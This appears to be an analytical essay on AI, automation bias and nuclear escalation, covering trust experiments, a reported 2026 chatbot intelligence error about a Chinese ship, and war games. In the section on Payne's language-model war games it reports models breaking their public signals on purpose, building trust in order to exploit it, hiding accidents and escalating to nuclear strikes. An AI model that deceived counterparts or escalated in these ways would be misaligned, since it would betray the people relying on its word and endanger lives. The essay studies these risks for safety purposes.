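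Whether the participants trusted the robot too much depends on what they could have known. Someone who is right 72% of the time should switch if an independent adviser is right more often than that. The robot described itself as fallible, but the participants never learned which answers were correct. They couldn't have detected its unreliability by counting disagreements, since an adviser as accurate as they were would have disagreed with them in about five of the 12 rounds, and the robot disagreed in six. The experiment is good evidence that people will defer to a machine without evidence that it is reliable, but it doesn't show that they would keep deferring after seeing it make mistakes.

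A much larger survey found that the effect depends on what people know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a target-identification task. Participants made a first identification, received advice and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice (algorithm aversion). Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little more, then levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty also mattered, as did whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

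Kahn and colleagues repeated this experiment in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. The cadets showed less automation bias and better-judged trust in the algorithm than 702 members of the public of similar age and education. This is encouraging for armies that train their officers to use AI, but the training may not explain the difference. The public sample came from nine countries and had answered about two years earlier, when fewer people used AI. The cadets were also volunteers, and they were answering a survey rather than making decisions in combat.

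Soldiers may trust machines less on moral questions. In the field study *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), participants received advice on a military dilemma from either a robot or a person. Many of those advised by the robot doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. People seldom describe themselves that way, however, so their written explanations are weaker evidence than a record of changed answers. An analyst judging what a ship is carrying, rather than whether a strike is morally right, may also assume that the software has better information.

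Better software can make people less vigilant. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Suppose a system makes mistakes in 1% of 10,000 reports, and people catch 90 of the 100 mistakes, so ten get through. If engineers reduce the error rate to 0.1% and people, now used to good reports, catch only three of the ten mistakes, seven get through. That is slightly fewer than before, even though the share of mistakes people catch has fallen from 90% to 30%.

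The risk of blame can also discourage people from overruling a machine. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who rejects the software's advice may be blamed personally if the decision turns out badly, while one who accepts it can blame the software. In a nuclear crisis, this effect might be weaker for a leader, who would be responsible for the result either way, than for an analyst several levels below.

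Evidence from real operations is scarce and disputed. Press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza seem to show people approving a machine's suggestions almost automatically, and one source described spending about 20 seconds on each target. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of the software reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders chose to accept. If so, the main problem was the threshold commanders set, and reviewers who took longer might have approved many of the same targets.

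Kahn and colleagues also use *Vincennes* as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that its combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner. The recordings in Fogarty's inquiry don't show this. They show that the system tracked a climbing aircraft, but the crew decided what kind of aircraft it was.

### The Chinese ship

The public account of the false report about a Chinese ship in spring 2026 comes from a CNN article by Lillis and Cohen, published on 18 September and based on four anonymous sources.

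An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals). It wrongly identified the ship as carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to write up the finding as a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made the conclusion look like ordinary analysis.

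CNN's text, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), cites four sources, all of whom described plans to intercept the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said that military aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely and discovered the chatbot's mistake only shortly before the planned operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that they stopped the operation before anything happened on the water, and the ship continued its voyage.

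Much about the incident is still unknown. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) reports that CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Keating notes that the report does not make clear exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials found the error. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had not responded when The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

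If the account is right, the original classification was premature. The underlying intelligence was available from the start, and a closer look at it was enough to stop the operation. The analyst, the report's readers and the commanders who sent up the aircraft all missed the mistake, even though they didn't have to respond within seconds, as an air-defence crew would. Extra time lets people check a classification, but they also need a reason to check it.

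Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That seems likely because the analyst accepted a false conclusion and passed it on, but we don't know what contrary evidence the analyst saw. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, gave Keating a more ordinary explanation: "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." She thinks AI makes it easier for such an officer to feel confident and harder to see where the information came from.

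American intelligence made a similar mistake without AI in 1993, when it wrongly reported that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such cargo. China protested angrily, but there was no fighting. That gives some reason to doubt one CNN source's claim that the 2026 report "almost started a war". An armed boarding during a war would have been more provocative than an inspection in port, but China would still have had to decide how to respond.

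The incident involved a machine error, a premature judgement and a military reaction, but no known deception, machine-speed exchange or Chinese military response. Public Chinese comment came after CNN's story, when Feng quoted a Chinese academic in the newspaper Global Times warning of the risks of putting speed before verification. The incident shows how an escalation loop can begin, but it provides no estimate of how much each cycle might amplify the crisis or how fast a full cycle might run.

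The Maritime Executive reports that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the military has no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes in choosing targets. Without knowing how many errors and how many correct reports the same tools produced, we can't tell whether the chatbot was less reliable than the analysts it was helping.

### Accurate information and a bad decision

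Even if a warning system made no mistakes, a leader would still face a hard decision. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Paul Slovic and Herbert Lin (2026) argue that AI could contribute to a catastrophe just by increasing the volume and speed of information reaching leaders. Some of it would be false, but accurate information without context could also mislead them. In one of their hypothetical cases, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official sees this as possible preparation.

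Slovic and Lin base their argument mainly on the psychology of large numbers. In what psychologists call psychic numbing, people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so two million deaths may hardly seem worse than 100,000. People can also focus on an immediate goal, such as saving their own troops, and overlook consequences that are harder to imagine, such as famine after a nuclear war.

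In a survey experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would end the fighting sooner and prevent further American troop deaths. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6% preferred it to continuing the ground war. Among those told it would kill two million, 20 times as many, support was only four percentage points lower, at 27.6%.

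When participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the one that would kill two million fell to 5.1%. But 40% supported one of the two, mostly the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000. The comparison made people notice the difference between the death tolls, but it also made 100,000 deaths look more acceptable. If leaders react similarly, software that lists military options could influence their choice by placing a strike beside a deadlier one, even if it recommends neither.

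The survey asked members of the public about an imaginary war, and a president with military advisers and real responsibility might react differently. It is fairly good evidence that accurate casualty figures do not guarantee a proportionate judgement. The survey did not test AI, so the claim that AI would make such judgements worse in a crisis rests on argument.

When software delivers reports faster than people can check them, it can delay the message that could end a crisis. Suppose an officer can check six reports an hour and software delivers ten. After three hours, 12 reports are waiting. If a correction to the first alarm arrives then and the officer works through the reports in order, the correction will wait two hours. The software could instead put the correction at the top of the list, if its designers had made it look for reports that contradict an earlier alarm.

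## What war games and simulations found

Researchers can't start a nuclear crisis as an experiment, so they study war games, in which people or language models make decisions for governments in an invented conflict. Unlike historians, they can rerun the same crisis with one condition changed. But they also write the rules, so some apparent findings about people or machines may be results of those rules.

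### Games played by people

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game about a future conflict in East Asia in which China, the United States and American allies all had many autonomous weapons. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they sometimes used the settings to signal resolve. RAND reported that the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation.

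A move-by-move account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan suggests that misunderstanding mattered at least as much as speed. Following its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. Nobody had died at that point, but the allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

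Attacking machines may have seemed a minor step because it killed nobody, but it drew crewed vessels into the fighting. RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when machines make the decisions and mostly people are exposed. Japan and the United States were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China's moves. One game with one group of players can't establish such a rule. It is also weak evidence about the effects of machine speed, because people play the game in moves and its rules have to stand in for that speed.

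*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirs up an uprising in a border region and claims the territory. In the second, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

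Some teams learned that they had a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. Others learned that the neighbour had the same kind of attack against them, and the rest learned both or neither. The assignment was random. The teams did not use their nuclear weapons early, although many strategists expect leaders to do so when they doubt that the weapons will keep working.

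| The team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Had the cyberattack, not vulnerable to one | 41% | 21% |
| Had the cyberattack and was vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, about 9% did, and all of them had the cyberattack. Many players on teams that were only vulnerable to a cyberattack said that doubts about their own weapons had made them more restrained. Confidence in the cyberattack was the greater danger, and even teams without it sometimes relied on it. In the second scenario, just over 30% of them wrote one into their plans.

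The result on nuclear use comes from about ten teams. Schneider and colleagues also deliberately made the cyberattack more powerful than a real one would probably be. The most important limit for studying escalation loops is that nobody played the neighbour, so each team wrote a plan and got no response.

To make sure they could retaliate, some vulnerable teams let junior commanders or automatic systems launch nuclear weapons. One team told its commanders to retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command system. In the second scenario, most teams that had the cyberattack attacked their opponent's command system (82% of those that were not vulnerable and 92% of those that were), and many players considered this one of the less escalatory options. If the teams had faced one another, one team's relatively cautious move could therefore have set off another team's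 nuclear weapons. A network fault that a commander mistook for an attack could also have set them off.

### Language models as national leaders

Researchers began putting language models in charge of imaginary countries once the models could follow a long scenario. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which a model ran eight countries at once for 14 simulated days. All five models tested tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. The models in both experiments are now long out of date.

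In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) used more recent models and let them play each other for much longer. In each game, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash led each of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

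On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then wrote a public signal of its intended action and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. They chose from 30 steps, which Payne had scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Nuclear signalling scored 125 and a limited nuclear strike 450. The models saw descriptions of the steps but not the scores.

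The two models acted simultaneously, and the one that acted more aggressively generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between their actions. A big enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, which gave them a reason to escalate further than each other. Real leaders may not have that reason, because a government does not automatically gain territory by being more aggressive.

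This makes one of Payne's most striking results harder to interpret. Eight of the 30 steps were concessions, from symbolic gestures to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest step any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which made up 6.9% of all choices. But under these rules, a model that made a concession usually lost territory and gained nothing that counted towards winning.

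Payne also reports that 95% of games reached the level of tactical nuclear use. His scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited nuclear strike, so this figure may include games in which a model made the threat but no model used a nuclear weapon.

### Accidents that looked deliberate

Payne's game is unusually useful for studying how an escalation loop starts because it included accidents. When a model chose any step from nuclear signalling upwards, the program sometimes replaced it with a step one to three places higher. The chance was 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on how the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. The program told the affected model that the escalation was unintended, but showed its opponent only the action.

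Accidents happened on 46 turns, and 18 of the 21 games (86%) had at least one. That percentage mainly reflects the games' rules. The games had at least 268 nuclear-level moves, or about 13 each. If each move has a 10% chance of an accident, about 75% of games with 13 such moves will have at least one. With a 15% chance, about 88% will. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how often real forces would make such mistakes.

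The program prompted models affected by accidents to consider telling their opponents, but none ever explicitly did. Some planned to exploit the confusion. After one accident, for example, Gemini wrote that its opponent probably now overestimated its willingness to take risks, and that it would use this impression to secure its gains. The opposing models treated the accidents as deliberate.

Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, which is the habit of explaining what others do by their character and overlooking their circumstances. But blaming the opponent was often a reasonable guess in this game, because the models also broke their word on purpose. Suppose 10% of a player's nuclear-level moves are accidents, which always go beyond its public signal. If it deliberately exceeds its signal in 60% of its other moves, about as often as Claude did at the highest levels, Bayes' rule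 gives:

P(accident, given that the move exceeded the signal) = 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60) ≈ 16%

If the player deliberately exceeds its signal in only 10% of its other moves, which is close to GPT-5.2's overall rate, the chance that a move exceeding the signal was an accident rises to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10), or about 53%. These figures are rough, because the rates Payne measured may include some accidents, but they show how a habit of deception can hide a real accident. No model tried to explain an accident, but a player that usually did what it had announced would have had a much better chance of being believed.

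Accidents also caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks in the tournament. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one game and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725) in another. In each case, an accident raised the choice to an all-out attack (1,000). Before the second attack, the model had described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Gemini chose the third all-out attack deliberately.

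The second accident moved GPT-5.2 up three steps, the most the rules allowed. If the same accident had happened to a model that was only signalling, it would have produced a nuclear threat but no explosion. An error of a given size can therefore do far more harm once leaders have escalated, even if errors are no more common then.

Every game in Payne's study used the accident rule, so without accident-free games for comparison, the study can't show how much of the later escalation the accidents caused. A researcher could measure this by saving a game just before an accident, continuing it many times with and without the accident, and comparing the outcomes. That would give something like a loop gain for the simulation, though not for real militaries.

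One scenario came close to testing a false alarm. Each player was warned that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike and that whoever struck first would probably survive. Both received this warning regardless of what the other intended, which resembles the mutual fear of surprise attack that Schelling described. Claude pointed out that its intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might cause the war it was trying to prevent. It began by pulling its forces back, and Gemini de-escalated too, but Claude later escalated and won.

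In another game with the same warning, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. By then, according to Gemini's written reasoning, GPT-5.2 had already used nuclear weapons and had announced a final warning three turns in a row. These games show that the same warning can lead to very different outcomes, but single games can't show which model handles warnings better.

### Deadlines and false promises

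Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a general limit of 40 turns. In the other 12, the models knew that the game would end after 12 to 20 turns and that the side with more territory would then win. GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) without a deadline to 900 (between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning) with one. The other two models' average aggression hardly changed. The wins in the table exclude games in which a model played itself.

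| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action score without a deadline | Average action score with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Its opponents had often expected its earlier restraint to continue. A safety test using only the games without deadlines would have been misleading about the model.

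The deadline may not explain all of the change. GPT-5.2's two medians come from six and eight games, and the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, defeat meant the end of the government and prison or execution for its leaders. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

The deadline also did not make the models hurry. They went through the same steps of written reasoning on the last turn as on the first, but after the last turn they would have no chance to recover. That resembles the closing window in Acton's damage-limitation scenario, but we can learn little from it about the haste of an air-defence operator who has seconds to read a screen.

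Claude kept to its public signals in 84% of its lowest-level moves but exceeded them in 60–70% of its moves above a score of 200. Payne interprets this as building trust in order to exploit it. But the paper is inconsistent about when the opponent saw a signal. In its most detailed description, each model saw the other's signal only on the next turn, together with the action. If that is right, the move was already known when the signal appeared, so a false signal could only affect what the opponent expected later.

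The models also always received accurate information about the opponent's actions, but not about whether those actions were intentional. Neither side could hide a missile launcher or fake an attack. The study is therefore better evidence about broken promises than about decoys, deepfakes or false ship positions.

Nuclear pressure rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level moves. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a short article about the study, applies this figure to battlefield nuclear use, but in the paper it covers all moves from nuclear signalling upwards. For moves at or above a limited strike, the paper's main text gives 18% and its appendix gives 14% (4 of 28 cases).

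The remaining 75% includes opponents that carried on as before, so it is not proof that each threat caused more escalation. Payne also gives no comparable rate for milder moves. If opponents rarely backed down after any move, the nuclear threats may have made little difference.

### The same question, asked five times

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave up the back-and-forth of a game to collect many more answers in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

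In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The two nuclear options' combined share of answers ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude never did.

That looks very different from a tournament in which 95% of games reached the level of nuclear use, even though GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Part of the difference arises because each game includes many choices. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games (1 − 0.98^31) would include at least one. The rest of the gap must come from other differences,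 such as Payne's scoring rules and scenarios, and how the models reacted to each other. Neither study's percentage is a fixed property of a model, so neither can be applied directly to a real crisis.

The models often gave different answers when asked the same question again. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some variation was inevitable, because Jensen and colleagues had set the models to answer with some randomness and shuffled the order of the options each time. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

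Advice that varies between runs could do harm even if each answer looked sensible. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five in response to a particular prompt. Staff who enter the prompt five times have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting that recommendation at least once. An officer who already favours a threat could then show the commander only that answer.

The country the models advised had a larger effect on their choices than added pressure did. On average, the models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States in otherwise identical scenarios. Adding pressure, with sentences that described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, increased the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points.

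Jensen and colleagues do not call the difference between countries a bias, because some governments do threaten to use nuclear weapons earlier than others. But an analyst who asks a model what a rival is likely to do may get an answer based partly on the rival's name. If the model predicts that North Korea will escalate more readily, the analyst may be quicker to see a North Korean precaution as preparation for an attack.

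The benchmark has no expert answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models are more or less aggressive than human advisers. It also doesn't let models ask for more information, an option that matters a great deal in a false alarm. A model that would have waited for another radar report had to choose one of the five responses, so the results can't show whether models classify threats too soon.

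### Whether better instructions help

Elbaum and Panter tested two simple ways to make a model less aggressive. They reused Rivera and colleagues' game, with one small model, Mistral-7B, running all eight countries. They scored the countries' actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation, and ran the game ten times with each change.

The first change was to lower the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Cutting it from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48%. The second was to add a short passage to the prompt. Asking the model to think about strategies for de-escalation reduced the score by 57%, and asking it to balance its goals against the risk of an unwanted reaction reduced it by 28%. Both instructions worked much better than a summary of research on escalation, about 50 words long, which reduced the score by only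 8%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Their results are a good reason to test a model with the instructions its users will actually give it, but weaker evidence that the problem is easy to solve. The countries still escalated during the 14 days, and the experiment used one small model and a scenario that began without a crisis. Payne's results suggest that restraint in a calm scenario can disappear when the model expects to lose.

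A lower escalation score isn't always better. Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, and a model that always recommended talks would get a very low score even if it ignored a real attack. To show that an instruction improves judgement, a test would have to include both false alarms and real attacks, and count the mistakes made in each.

### What a turn leaves out

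A turn in these games has no fixed length. Payne's models could be making one decision a minute or one a week under the same rules. The games can therefore show how one choice affects the next, but not how long each round of escalation would take. Timing the software would measure only how long the models take to write their answers.

Turn-based play also removes the main advantage of speed, which is the chance to act twice before the opponent acts once. In Payne's games both sides moved together, however long either took to decide. A model therefore never received a new report while still processing the last one, or an order to stop after it was too late.

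No humans supervised these games either. The models wrote about 780,000 words during the tournament, or roughly 1,200 for each side on each turn. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about five minutes to read one side's reasoning for a single turn, and longer to check it. In a real crisis, the opponent might have acted several times before the person finished, or a commander might have accepted the recommendation unread, which would make automation bias more likely.

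To measure speed, researchers would need to run both sides' software against a clock, with events arriving whether or not anyone was ready and people able to question or stop the machines. The timing would be realistic only if the communications and forces in the game also had realistic delays. The European Leadership Network has called on governments and funders to support more experimental games that show how people and machines work together under pressure.

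### Simulations as an aid to analysts

Some researchers think that asking whether models would start a nuclear war misses their main use. Leo Keay's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by RUSI, responds to the work at King's College London, where Payne is a professor. It argues that abstract contests between models reveal little about real crises, and that models are more useful for helping people explore how a crisis might develop than for predicting how it will end.

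Keay gives a model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from earlier war games, and has it work through specific scenarios hundreds of times, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. The model must explicitly weigh escalation against restraint. In these simulations, nuclear use usually came when one side was about to lose the conventional war in the region, well before its survival as a state was at risk. Nuclear use was mostly limited, and the simulations most often ended in stalemates, pauses and bargaining after severe damage.

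Keay reports that exercises with human participants led to similar conclusions. This offers some support, but the article does not give the number of runs that ended in each way. The agreement may also simply reflect shared assumptions, if the model was trained on the doctrine and war games that shaped the human players' expectations. Even hundreds of runs are not independent opinions, because they all come from the same model.

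Analysts can use simulations to find overlooked dangers even if the runs aren't independent and the frequencies of their outcomes are inaccurate. If one simulation in a thousand showed a routine software update disabling a radar just as an opponent began an exercise, an analyst could check the real schedules and move the update.

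## What can slow or stop the loop

Governments can try to prevent the first false alarm, give people more time to judge it, or keep one side's reaction from alarming the other. Preventing false alarms means fewer loops start, but any that do start can still grow if the loop gain is above 1. Lowering the gain works whatever caused the first alarm, but it usually means accepting some risk of reacting too late to a real attack.

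### Confirmation that is really independent

Sensors that work on different physical principles, such as heat and radar, rarely make the same mistake. In the invented warning system, when two independent sensors both raised an alarm, the threat was real about half the time.

Now suppose that one in ten of each sensor's errors comes from something the two share, such as a data link or a piece of software. Each sensor wrongly flags 0.1% of the 10,000 harmless events a year, so the shared fault alone causes 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 false double alarm a year. Then:

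P(attack, given a double alarm) ≈ 0.0098 / (0.0098 + 1) ≈ 1%

A small overlap in the sensors' errors reduces the chance that a double alarm is real from one in two to one in a hundred. Even if the sensors shared only 1% of their errors, a double alarm would be real only about 8% of the time. The second sensor still helps, since an alarm from one sensor was real only about one time in a thousand.

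AI can introduce this kind of overlap. Agahi describes Pentagon plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. If one model interprets all the data, its mistakes can affect how every source is read. Two chatbots with similar training may also make the same mistake, and so may two analysts who use the same outdated target record. One safeguard is to let officers see each sensor's data separately, as NORAD did after 1980, though this takes up some of the time that combining the data was meant to save.

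AI can also check the sensors themselves. Agahi suggests using it to look for unusual readings that indicate a fault. Such a check might have caught the random 2s from NORAD's failed chip.

### Tracing claims and testing for deception

If each claim in the report about the Chinese ship had linked to the document or intercept behind it, a reader could have seen which claims had no support. Such links would also show when several reports came from one source, so a commander would not count the same signal more than once.

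The software should create these links when it retrieves each document, because a chatbot that writes its own references may invent them. A link shows only that a document exists, so someone still has to read the document to check that it supports the claim. The main obstacle is secrecy, since intelligence agencies often hide their sources even from colleagues, and a reader without access can't make that check.

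To test a system against deception, a military can have one team try to fool it with decoys, false ship positions and doctored images, though this covers only the tricks that the team thinks of. CSET recommends adding safeguards that detect tampering and involving senior decision-makers in testing so that they learn how the systems fail. It also warns that making AI more robust in one respect often makes it perform worse in another. For example, a detector trained to reject dummy launchers might flag ordinary lorries more often.

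CSET would also limit AI to narrow questions and leave people to interpret an opponent's intent. Software might count the launchers that have left their shelters, while analysts judge why they left. This makes sense for escalation loops, in which the count is often right but the explanation is wrong. But people misjudge intentions too, and a frightening count may influence them even without an explanation from the software.

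### Buying time

A warning that includes its uncertainty gives the next person a reason to keep checking, but a single probability can lead that person to count the crisis twice. Suppose a crisis has raised the chance of attack from 1% to 5%, and a new signal has a likelihood ratio of 3. Software that takes the crisis into account will report a probability of 14%. If a commander then raises that figure because of the same crisis, the result is about 45%. The software could avoid this by reporting the strength of the new evidence separately from its assumption about the crisis. However, nobody can check whether nuclear attack alarms rated at 14% are real 14% of the time.

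A military can also require a delay before it does anything that its opponent could see. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *q* the share of false alarms that staff would recognise during the delay, and *D* the extra harm from waiting if the attack is real. The delay is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × q × C_false > p × D

If *p* is 5% and *q* is 50%, waiting is better unless *D* is more than 9.5 times the harm from a false alarm. On 3 June 1980, a three-minute delay would probably have kept the American bombers' engines off, because staff recognised the error within that time. But if the attack had been real, with a submarine missile perhaps ten minutes away, the United States could have lost some of the bombers by waiting those three minutes.

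Faster analysis could leave time for such delays. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) argues that AI could greatly reduce the risk of inadvertent escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants governments to use AI to gain time instead of rushing decisions. But commanders may prefer to act sooner. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, telling the Senate in 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate decision-making", though it would remain subordinate to human authority.

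Forces that can survive an attack reduce *D*, because leaders can wait and still retaliate. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that leaders may have only minutes to decide under launch on warning, but may have days or weeks in other situations. But survivable forces are expensive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* puts the cost of modernising American nuclear forces at $1.7 trillion or more over 30 years, though this includes bombers and silo-based missiles as well as submarines.

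Someone with authority to order retaliation also has to survive. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the Soviet Union's answer, a semi-automatic system called Dead Hand. Once switched on, it monitored for radiation, ground shocks and changes in air pressure from a nuclear explosion. If it detected them and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker. In principle, this allowed Soviet leaders to ignore a doubtful warning, since retaliation did not depend on their firing before an attack hit. But if the system made a mistake, a junior officer might have been the only check left.

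### Talking to the other side

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A denial over the hotline is weak evidence, but a caller can give facts that the other side can check. For example, a government could say that a rocket is carrying scientific instruments and give its expected course, which the other side's radar could confirm within minutes. A hotline costs very little, but it works only if both sides answer it and can be sure who is calling.

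Advance notice can prevent a false alarm. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. In the 1995 rocket incident, Norway's notice reached a ministry and went no further, which suggests that notices should go directly to the people and software that assess warnings. Notices can also help a deceiver pass off preparations for war as an exercise, as Egypt did in 1973. They are therefore more useful for a single rocket than for a large movement of troops, because radar can check the rocket's course.

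In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. They modeled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which required the American and Soviet navies to keep their ships at a safe distance, not to simulate attacks on each other, and to meet regularly to discuss incidents. A similar agreement could set rules for how drones and uncrewed ships behave near an opponent's forces. It could also give governments an established way to say that a machine had acted against their wishes.

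A government's claim that an attack was a software accident can be hard to trust, because it could say the same about a deliberate attack. In Payne's war games, a player that usually kept its word would have been much easier to believe after an accident. Regular meetings might help governments build a record of keeping their word before a crisis. Governments could also share data from the machine involved, though the data might reveal how the machine works.

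Limits on software would be harder to enforce. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked the same from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can show that an AI system will behave safely, and a military could replace the software after the inspectors left. Rules about visible behaviour avoid much of this problem, because each side can see whether a drone has come too close.

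### Can one side pause alone?

A military circuit breaker would automatically restrict some operations when fighting grew too quickly. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article suggests measuring escalation by the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. A treaty would require every military AI system to include the breaker, which would pause or reduce offensive action but leave surveillance running. A financial exchange can impose its five-second pause on everyone trading there, but no authority on a battlefield could impose a breaker on both sides.

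If the original alarm was false, one side can still stop the loop by pausing, even if the other doesn't. Once A stops making threatening moves, B has nothing new to react to, so the loop should end after B responds to A's earlier moves. Perroots did something similar in 1983 when he advised against raising the American alert level. But if B is really attacking, a pause gives it time to do more damage.

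A one-sided breaker would therefore be safer if it stopped only actions that look like preparations for an attack, such as dispersing launchers or jamming distant radars, and left air defences on. The air defences could still shoot down an airliner by mistake, so they would need a separate check. Stopping dispersal could also leave the launchers exposed, so the breaker would suit a country whose forces can survive without dispersing.

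An opponent could also exploit the breaker. The article acknowledges that an aggressor might achieve its aims without triggering the pause. An opponent might also use decoys to trigger the pause and then attack. Keeping the threshold secret would make both harder, but the other side would then not know when to expect restraint.

### What the human-control pledges cover

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but the promises differ in how much of the process they cover.

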